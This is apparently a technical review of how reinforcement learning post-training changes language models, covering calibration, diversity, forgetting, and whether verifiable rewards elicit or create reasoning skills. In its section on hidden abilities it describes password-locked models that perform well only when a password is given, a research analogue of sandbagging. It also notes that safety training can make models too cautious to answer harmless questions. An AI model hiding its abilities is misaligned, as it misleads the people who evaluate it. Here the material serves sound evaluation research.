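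OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU with its accuracy. The two matched closely before post-training and significantly less closely afterwards. GPT-4's post-training included more than RL, so this comparison doesn't isolate RL's effect.

There is a simple reason to expect RL to have this effect. Suppose a model faces many two-option questions that look alike to it, and its preferred option is right 70% of the time. A calibrated model gives that option 70%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the preferred option earns 0.7 on average and the other 0.3. By the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, with $\beta=0.1$, the odds become

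$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1}\approx127$$

The trained model assigns 99% probability to its preferred option but is still right only 70% of the time. Always choosing the likelier answer earns more reward than sometimes choosing the other, so training pushes the model towards near-certainty. A preference reward would have the same effect if annotators usually favoured the correct answer.

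In this idealised case the information about uncertainty survives. An option that started at 60% would end at 92%, so the less certain answer still has the lower probability. Using questions with known answers, a developer could work out that 92% corresponds to 60% and 99% to 70%. *BaseCal* (2026) takes a related approach, correcting confidence with signals from the base model instead of labelled answers.

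A different reward could also prevent the problem when a model states its confidence in words. A pass/fail reward is the same whether the model states 55% or 99% confidence. If the model instead receives a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ when it is right and $q^2$ when it is wrong, where $q$ is its stated confidence, it minimises its average penalty by reporting its true chance of being right.

A model's confidence can also depend on a question's wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base version of Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version on paraphrased questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual wordings, but the chat model's answers changed more between paraphrases. A calibration score based on a single wording can therefore be misleading for a chat model.

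### Variety of output

Bai and colleagues report that RL-trained models typically have much narrower output distributions. Ordinary language models were more than ten times as likely as their RL-trained models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word such as "father". This left too few cases to measure gender bias, so the researchers redesigned the test. On the new test, the large RL-trained models' biases resembled those of ordinary language models sampled at a lower temperature.

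Some of the narrowing comes from SFT. Ouyang and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences that differ in a social stereotype and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. On the CrowS-Pairs dataset, average entropy (higher means more even) fell from 0.41 bits for GPT-3 to 0.24 after SFT, then rose to 0.33 after PPO, or to 0.41 when RL also included pretraining text. But this test measures only indirectly how varied a model's own writing is.

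Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data, but produced substantially less varied outputs. A less varied model can still give a user more to choose from if more of its outputs are any good. Suppose 100 samples from a base model contain 90 different stories, 20 of them readable, while 100 from a preference-trained model contain 50 different stories, 45 of them readable. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-trained models produced more variety than base models when it counted only outputs of adequate quality.

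Annotators' tastes could narrow the output even if training worked perfectly. Suppose that, of two equally good answers, annotators tend to prefer the more familiar one, and that familiarity corresponds to probability under the reference model. The reward is then $r(y)=q(y)+a\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is quality and $a$ is the strength of the taste. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

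$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+a/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

If two equally good jokes start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $a$ is five times $\beta$, they end at 92% and 8%. For equally good answers, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature, which is consistent with Bai and colleagues' observation about gender bias. This does not prove that annotators caused the narrowing, because RL can also reduce variety when the reward does not favor familiar text.

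*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) distinguishes a collapse in the variety of a model's default answers from a loss of "in-context steerability", the ability of a prompt to move the model to a different perspective. The collapse does less practical harm if steerability remains, because users can still get an unusual view by asking for it.

### Telling lost abilities from hidden ones

A benchmark score can fall because a model has lost an ability or because the ability is suppressed, and scores on reading tests are especially sensitive to how an answer is phrased. The reading test DROP includes a question about which age group in a city had the second most people, with the reference answer "25 to 44". A model that gives the right answer in a full, polite sentence gets less than half marks, because most of its words are not in the reference.

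Worked examples in the prompt show the model what kind of answer to give. InstructGPT's results allow a comparison of each trained model with GPT-3 under the same conditions, which shows how much of each loss the examples recover.

| 175-billion model | Points behind GPT-3, no examples | Points behind GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| DROP, after SFT | 11.7 | 0.6 ahead |
| DROP, after PPO | 14.5 | 7.5 |
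| DROP, after PPO with pretraining text | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD, after PPO | 20.6 | 17.8 |
| Translation, after PPO | 14.8 | 13.4 |

The SFT model had evidently kept its ability to answer DROP questions, since a few examples brought it level with GPT-3. Examples also recovered most of the DROP loss that remained after mixing in pretraining text. They recovered little of the loss on SQuAD and translation after plain PPO. The model may have lost some ability on those tasks, but another prompt might have worked better, especially if preference training makes models as sensitive to wording as it seems to have made Llama 2.

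Light retraining is a stronger test, and Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models provide a standard for it because they certainly had the hidden skill. They were trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a specific password, and weakly otherwise, even if it contained a wrong password. A single demonstration often unlocked these skills, so a preference-trained model that needed thousands of translated sentences to recover its French would look much more like a model that had lost the skill. However, the researchers hid the skills with SFT, and RL might hide a skill in a way that takes more retraining to undo.

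Weight averaging works well as a remedy but is less useful as a test. The averaged model contains part of the old weights, so an ability that returns may have come from them even if the trained model had lost it. Safety training can also lower test scores by making a model too cautious to answer harmless questions. Sun and colleagues accept that refusals and sensitive benchmarks may explain part of the decline they measured.

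### Forgetting under RL and under SFT

Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL generally causes less forgetting than SFT, although InstructGPT's results suggest the opposite, at least in the largest model. When they compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task, RL preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. In their account, forgetting depends on how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence on the new task, and RL tends to find a solution close to where it began.

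The formula for ideal training shows why this is plausible. With a pass/fail reward, the closest policy that always succeeds is the starting policy with its wrong answers removed. If the starting policy succeeds with probability $c$, the distance to that policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\frac{1}{c}$$

For a success rate of 25%, this distance is 1.4. Suppose instead that SFT teaches the model to reproduce one particular 200-token solution written by someone else, and that the starting policy gives its tokens a geometric mean probability of 50%. The distance is then $200\log 2$, or 139, which is 100 times as large, although both trained policies solve the problem every time.

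By this reasoning, how far training moves a model depends on where the answers come from and how varied they are. SFT on a large, representative sample of the model's own correct answers would move the model toward the same nearby policy as RL. RL could also move the model a long way if it settled on a single solution, as it can without a KL penalty. The larger shift from SFT on outside answers may be worthwhile when the model cannot produce a correct answer itself.

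Two results suggest that training a model on its own answers does not always protect its abilities. Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B on the best of its own answers and still saw reading and translation decline. In OpenAI's experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a KL penalty a hundred times the default did not reverse the declines on SQuAD or DROP. However, SFT alone had already lowered the SQuAD score of a model that size from 52.0 to 36.9, so some of the damage may have come before RL, which makes the second result weaker evidence.

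Neither result refutes the narrower claim about equal performance on a new task. With a preference reward, the task is never fully solved, so training can keep raising the reward and moving the policy further from the starting model. Lin and colleagues observed this, and found that the alignment tax grew as the reward rose. By contrast, once all of a model's attempts at a mathematics problem with a checkable answer succeed, it has no more reward to gain from that problem.

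## Verifiable rewards: the evidence that the base model already had the solutions

A program that checks answers can easily grade a thousand attempts at a problem, so researchers can measure coverage (whether any attempt succeeds) as well as reliability (how often attempts succeed). Yue and colleagues measured both for language models before and after RLVR. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually solved more. This is the main evidence that RLVR elicits solutions the base model could already produce.

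### The crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The RL versions came from SimpleRLZoo, an open project that trained them with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The study also included two models from other groups, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had strong scores on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a hard American school competition. It also covered programming problems and mathematics problems with images. In those two areas, RL started from a fine-tuned model, mainly because training straight from a base model tends to be unstable there.

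Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. At each step, the sampler excluded the least likely tokens, which together held roughly 5% of the probability, so no success depended on a very unlikely token. The researchers drew 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest ones.

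The base models caught up with the RL-trained models after tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On AIME24, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models were nearly 30% ahead of their base models at first but fell behind as the number of attempts increased. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems.

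Some of these benchmarks leave RL little room to widen coverage. Qwen2.5-7B solves 96.2% of MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH test set, within 256 attempts, so training could add at most 19 problems. Yue and colleagues trained this model on 2,000 competition problems with six RL algorithms, and at this stage of training its coverage had hardly changed. With 256 attempts per problem, all six versions scored slightly above the base model on MATH500. On 821 unseen competition problems, three scored just above the base model's 69.1% and three below it, the lowest at 67.0%.

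The six algorithms were also similarly reliable, solving 24% to 28% of the unseen problems with one attempt, compared with 10% for the base model. These single-attempt scores were all more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, and Yue and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are far from using everything the base model can do. But all six used the same starting model, the same problems and a pass/fail reward on the model's own answers, so their similar results are weak evidence about RL that uses search or rewards intermediate steps.

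Coverage did fall when the GRPO run continued:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on unseen ones. Much of this late gain looks like overfitting, since by step 450 the run had gone through its 2,000 training problems almost 29 times. The small training set may also explain part of the lost coverage. The run made about 230 attempts at each problem, and the base model had failed about a third of the problems in 256 attempts, so RL would have had few successes to reinforce on that third.

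Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that newer base models needed more samples per problem to catch up with their RL-trained versions. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base still trailed its RL-trained version by 4.6 points at k=128. At k=256 the two were nearly equal, with the base model at 61.6% and the RL-trained version at 61.4%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the base version scored 68.3% at k=256 and the RL-trained version 66.8%.

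### Which problems each model solved

Yue and colleagues found little sign that RL lets a model solve new problems while losing others, an exchange that equal coverage could hide. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

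These lists depend partly on luck, since a test can miss a problem that the model solves only rarely. The model may still be able to solve the four AIME problems that disappeared, but less often than before.

The trained models' less varied output explains part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its output had the same entropy as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training, instead of the 8 used in the main runs, also improved pass@128, but the base model still had higher coverage once enough answers were sampled.

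### Lucky guesses

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model might therefore gain when the number of attempts, k, is large because its answers are more varied than the RL-trained model's. Zhang and colleagues counted 9.4 different final answers per 16 attempts from their base model and 8.0 from the RL-trained one.

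Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were guesses by reading the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then produced a valid derivation for five of six hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for four of six.

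Even these checks were somewhat lenient. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions to AIME24 problems as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model has to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The model used a sound method and did not guess, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

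Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, using a smaller, 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024.

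The judge's mistakes could affect the two models unequally. If a base model finds one valid solution in 1,024 attempts and the judge wrongly rejects it, the problem counts as unsolved, whereas a model with 300 valid solutions would still get credit despite many such errors. If the judge accepts invalid reasoning, it would instead help whichever model guesses more. Wen and colleagues report that manual checks confirmed that the judge was reliable.

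They also prove that GRPO tends to make valid reasoning more common. Let $p$ be the share of answers with valid reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that valid reasoning ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the same chance for invalid reasoning, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of an answer with valid reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

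which is positive whenever $\alpha>\beta$. This supports their claim that RL improves reasoning as well as answers. It doesn't show that the reasoning is new, because the model must already produce some valid reasoning for GRPO to reinforce.

Stricter marking may therefore change the verdict on particular mathematics benchmarks, but guessing cannot easily explain why the curves also crossed in programming.

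### Success without a checker

A user who cannot recognise the right answer gains little from a model that finds it once in 1,024 attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter base model solved 30.0% of the AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts. When they took its most frequent answer from the 16, accuracy averaged 16.7%, below the 19.3% that the RL-trained model achieved with a single attempt.

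So RL gave users something they couldn't get by voting over the base model's sampled answers. Whether that counts as a new capability depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to investigate where the solutions came from, and they state that they are not measuring practical usefulness.

### Whether the base model would write the same answers

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's answers would surprise the base model. Perplexity measures this. For an answer of $T$ tokens it is

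$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

and a low value means that the base model finds the tokens likely on average. They took two AIME24 problems and sampled 16 answers to each from both models. The RL-trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the base model's own range, so they resembled what the base model was most inclined to write.

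A sample of two problems is small. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a few unlikely but decisive tokens can barely change it. Suppose the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 90%. The perplexity is 1.11. If five decisive tokens instead have a probability of 0.1%, the perplexity rises only to 1.15, but the whole answer becomes about $6\times10^{14}$ times less likely.

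Zhang and colleagues' main experiment suggests that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the gain from RL. The base model generated the answers, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the RL-trained model's, they inserted the RL-trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions. Pass@1 on AIME rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from RL. Forcing every answer to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word, raised it only to 13.2%. With that opening, using the base model's most likely token at the disagreements gave 14.7%, still below 18.4%, so the RL-trained model's choice of tokens mattered.

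The combined model solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, 6.1 percentage points more than the RL-trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar but less certain. The extra reliability therefore doesn't have to come with a loss of coverage. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show whether RL created new lines of reasoning, because the combined model is a different policy from either of its parts.

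### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RL mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, a better way of sampling the base model should achieve much the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which draws whole answers from

$$p_\alpha(y)\propto p(y)^\alpha$$

with $\alpha=4$. An answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature applies the same exponent to one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose an answer can open with step A, which leads to a single continuation, or with step B, which leads to two. If the three complete answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, low-temperature sampling compares $0.4^4$ with $0.6^4$ and opens with A only 16% of the time. Power sampling compares $0.4^4$ with $0.3^4+0.3^4$ and opens with A 61% of the time.

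Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates the distribution. It picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. It needs no training or checker, but it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

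| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on MATH problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone produced two-thirds of the gain from RL. Power sampling added about 6 points, and its coverage stayed above that of the RL-trained model. These solutions were evidently common enough in the base model's outputs to be found without a checker. Karan and Du report larger advantages over RL with Phi-3.5-mini, but GRPO was a weak baseline there because it had raised MATH500 by less than a point and lowered HumanEval from 21.3% to 13.4%.

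Zhang and colleagues got much smaller gains from power sampling. Across three models, it recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain on MATH500, and on AIME it did not consistently beat always choosing the most likely token. Part of the difference comes from their baseline, sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already includes some sharpening. Their RL runs also used different models and a different set of problems. Power sampling favours answers that are likely under the base model, whereas RL favours correct answers, and on hard problems the likely answers are probably correct less often.

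### The pretraining mix and habits of reasoning

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so researchers can rarely tell what a base model had seen. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open data. The data included worked solutions in several recognisable formats, some in code and some in ordinary language. They then trained the models with RL on GSM8K problems.

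Within the first pass over those problems, each model came to use one format almost exclusively, usually the most accurate one. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in that of another dataset, TinyGSM, and RL moved it almost entirely to TinyGSM. A second model had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 and began with a similar split. RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1, although its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate, and it ended with a lower score. A pass/fail reward can therefore amplify a less accurate format that pretraining has made common.

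The choice of format doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a model pretrained only on TinyGSM still improved. After RL on GSM8K alone, several of the larger models also gained about 10 points on the harder MATH-500 problems, with the largest gains in models that had seen similar problems in pretraining. On AIME, Zhao and colleagues found that pass@1 hardly changed but pass@64 improved, which is evidence against the idea that RL always narrows coverage.

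Even before RL, base models also check their results and go back after mistakes, according to a 2025 paper by Gandhi and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues cite. In the flawed AIME solution from Yue and colleagues, for example, the base model reached a negative number of residents, wrote that this was impossible and tried again.

RL changes how often and where a model uses these habits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model already wrote "Wait" 0.3 times per answer, and the RL-trained model wrote it 5.7 times. But when they forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. RL may therefore have taught the model when a check is worthwhile.

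### Random and wrong rewards

If RL only brings out what a model already has, the reward might not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong label, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

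*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Random rewards should otherwise cancel out over many samples, because each answer is rewarded as much as it is penalised. With a typical limit of 20%, clipping stops a token at 2% from rising past 2.4%, but a token at 90% would have a ceiling of 108%, so clipping never limits its rise. Random updates therefore tend to favour what was already common, which in this model included a useful habit of reasoning in code-like steps.

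*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained with false rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. One rival explanation is that the benchmark was in the pretraining data, a problem known as contamination. The review cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

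*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models on strings of random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss, so contamination can't easily explain its results. An OLMo-2 checkpoint's score on held-out problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, provided each string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Nothing in the questions or rewards could have taught these models mathematics, so the gains must have come from abilities they already had.

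A weak starting score also makes such gains look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that RL should at least beat the improvement from a better prompt, which requires no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team behind the random-reward experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500. Karan and Du gained 19.4 points on the same model by lowering the temperature. A 20-point rise on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of a new skill.

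Contamination weakens Yue and colleagues' evidence too. A base model that has memorised part of a benchmark may recall an answer once in several hundred attempts, which would inflate its coverage. But their Llama model showed the same crossing, as did the models they tested on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, which are less likely to have been in the pretraining data.

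### Distillation

Distillation trains one model on answers written by a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Yue and colleagues found that its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested. By contrast, the base model overtook Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained from it with RL, as k grew. They conclude that distillation, unlike RLVR, introduces new reasoning patterns.

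This is a fair comparison of two ways to improve the small model, and the result is unsurprising because a written solution carries much more information than a pass/fail reward. However, DeepSeek had trained the teacher with large-scale RL. The experiment shows that outside solutions can widen a model's coverage, but not whether RL helped the teacher find them.

### How far the result extends

Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from short academic runs. In a conference talk on the paper, Yue presented a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a model with near-frontier reasoning scores at the time, and said that the conclusion also held for that model. His summary was narrower than the paper's, because it concerned current RLVR in the open-source community and left open whether RL could discover new strategies for language models.

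That narrower claim is well supported. With pass/fail rewards on a fixed set of problems and a few hundred updates, these recipes mostly made the model more reliable at producing solutions it already had, and longer training on the same problems reduced coverage somewhat. The paper's stronger claim, that the base model sets an upper bound on what RLVR can reach, doesn't follow from these experiments. The training had little chance of crossing such a bound, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce on a problem the model never solves. Similarly, a study of only OpenAI's randomly initialised Minecraft agent would have suggested that RL could not teach the game. Later experiments with longer runs and graded problems test the bound more directly.

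## Verifiable rewards: the evidence that training builds new skills

A solution that first appears after RL may already have been in the pretraining text. Several research groups rule this out by inventing tasks and controlling exactly what a model learns before RL begins. In some of these experiments, RL produced solutions that the starting model had not found in a thousand attempts. In others, RL produced no solution, even though the model had mastered every step it needed.

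### A grammar with known rules

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe invented a small language of 20 letters for *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Each letter can expand into one to three fixed strings, and no two letters share a string, so each string contracts back to only one letter. They trained a network from scratch on random chains of these rewrites, which had no goal and applied only one rule per line.

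In the RL task, the researchers expanded a single letter several times, and the model's goal was to contract the result back to that letter. The reward was 1 if each line followed on from the last and the final letter was right, and 0 otherwise. The checker did not test whether each rewrite obeyed the grammar, so the model could also earn rewards with rules it had made up.

The problems were hard because answers could be at most 256 tokens long. At level 1, the rule-by-rule solution fits within the limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, and each further level adds another step. Training used levels 1 to 3. Before RL, the base model solved these shares of 16 held-out problems per level:

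| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

After RL, the model solved problems from levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts by using compound rules, which combine several single rules in one line. For example, if the grammar contracts "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", a model that applies one rule at a time turns "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". The RL-trained model turned "bae" directly into "a". It also learned to apply unrelated rules together. If "dff" contracts to "b", it could turn "dffae" into "bc" in one line.

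Because the researchers knew every rule, they could classify every line the model wrote. Most early successes used single rules. Compound rules started to become more common around training step 5,000 and overtook single rules around step 12,500. By the end of training, most compound rewrites reused a rule that the model had found earlier.

The base model failed all 16,384 attempts at each of levels 4 and 5, but its average success rate at each level could still have been as high as 0.018%, at 95% confidence. Even so, RL cannot have directly reinforced rare solutions at those levels, because training included no problems that long.

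The token limit is a more serious reservation. The base model failed partly because its usual method, applying one rule at a time, did not fit within the limit. With more tokens, it might have solved the same problems. RL taught the model to take several steps at once, but added no facts about the grammar, since every valid compound rule follows from the single rules.

### Why training on successes alone stalled

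Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts the same problems and then trains by next-token prediction on the attempts that earned the reward. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster than RL at first but soon levelled off, and it fell furthest behind on the hardest problems.

The fine-tuned model tried many rewrites that were not single rules, so too little exploration does not explain the difference. Most of those rewrites were invalid. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy whole rewarded answers, including any invalid rewrites in them, whereas GRPO compares successes with failures, which tends to make invalid rewrites rarer.

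With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction. For a pass/fail reward $r$,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\mid r=1\big]=\frac{\nabla P(r=1)}{P(r=1)}$$

The left side is the average update from imitating successes, and the right side is the direction that raises the success rate fastest, scaled by a positive number. This explains why rejection fine-tuning starts well. But in the experiment the model wrote only four answers per problem, and a sample that small can be skewed by lucky answers. Once the model has copied an invalid rewrite from a lucky answer, it writes that rewrite more often, and the method does nothing to correct this.

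The result also depended on how the pretraining data was arranged. The researchers pretrained two models on data with about the same share of contractions, but in one model's data the contractions more often came one after another. RL produced far more compound rules in that model. The base model therefore needed training on sustained runs of contractions, in addition to enough examples of each rule.

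### The same experiment with a pretrained language model

A compound rule in the grammar is a fixed string, so the model might have memorised it. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values through gates. The exclusive-or gate, written ⊕, gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B ⊕ B is always false and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) always equals A. Removing one gate at a time reduces this expression to A in two lines, while a compound step does it in one.

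The researchers gave the gates meaningless names so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge of them. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to remove single gates, then trained it with GRPO on final answers alone. With a limit of 128 tokens, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose gate-by-gate solution fitted, but rarely solved circuits with longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 within 16 attempts when the gate-by-gate solution was one, two, three and four gates too long. All of these successes used a valid compound step, and none relied on an invalid one.

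The variable names changed from problem to problem, so a memorised string would have been useless. The table shows how often the model correctly applied four simplifications that were absent from its supervised fine-tuning data. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

| Simplification | Needed during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) = X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) = X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
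| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) = X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X = X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three, the part containing Y is always true or always false. The model never applied the last, which works for a different reason. RL had taught the model an operation that extended only to a closely related one.

Renaming the gates does not remove what Qwen3-4B learned about logic in earlier training. Once the model has learned what a renamed gate does, it may match it to a familiar gate and apply simplification rules it had already learned. The grammar experiment is the cleaner test because its model had no earlier training.

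### Combining two known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings. Their model first learned to predict the output of single functions such as $f$ and $g$. RL then taught it to predict $g(f(x))$ for combinations it had never seen, and it also solved problems with more than two functions, which RL had not included. The skill carried over to a different task, where the model knew the basic operations but had not practised combining them. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

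For the model to learn to combine functions, the training problems had to require it. In their blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but did not teach it to chain them. They also object to the evidence from crossing pass@k curves, such as Yue and colleagues', because they think it holds only for tasks on which the base model already does well.

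*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its problems chain several calculations in a finite number system, and RL trained the model on chains of three to five calculations. RL substantially improved the model's performance on these longer chains if supervised fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those examples, RL produced no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

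The length of the training problems may explain the conflict. Suppose a model passes a result correctly from one part to the next 5% of the time. It would complete a two-part chain 5% of the time, but a five-part chain, which requires passing results correctly four times, only about six times in a million. Yuan and colleagues' training problems included simple combinations, so their model probably earned some rewards early on.

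Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested whether a model needs both skills before RL can teach it to combine them. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on invented biographies to recall facts from memory, to read facts from the prompt, or to do both. They then ran RL on 12,800 questions that combined the two skills. Such a question might ask for the occupation of an editor's business partner, where the prompt names the editor and the model has to remember the partner.

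The model with both skills nearly doubled its score, while models with only one skill did not generalise well. Two other models had learned directly from combined questions and started RL with scores similar to those of the model with both skills, but gained almost nothing. After RL, the model that began with both skills was still ahead of its starting policy at 512 attempts per question. When the starting policy had trained on combined questions instead, it caught up with its RL-trained version by 32 attempts.

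Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL created a way of combining memory with context that the starting policy lacked. Their own scores make this doubtful, because the model with both skills could evidently combine them some of the time before RL. On a single attempt, it answered 35% of combined questions of familiar kinds and 24% of those involving relations that its question-and-answer training had left out. Training on as few as 50 combined examples also improved it significantly, with either RL or ordinary fine-tuning. RL did widen coverage, but the starting model was already earning plenty of rewards.

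### Qu's three regimes

Qu proposes that these conflicting results come from models in different states before RL, and suggests two measurements to tell the states apart. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within the largest feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each step when someone supplies the right intermediate result and names the operation. If $q_j$ is the success rate on step $j$, primitive coverage is

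$$\hat c=\min_j q_j$$

because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. The two measurements give three regimes:

- In the amplification regime, the model can do the steps and sometimes produces complete solutions. RL makes those solutions more common.
- In the composition-limited regime, the model can do every step but rarely or never puts them together. RL can teach the combination only if some attempts succeed. Otherwise the model needs worked examples, easier problems or rewards for partial progress.
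- In the acquisition-limited regime, the model cannot do at least one of the steps, and further supervised training has to supply it first.

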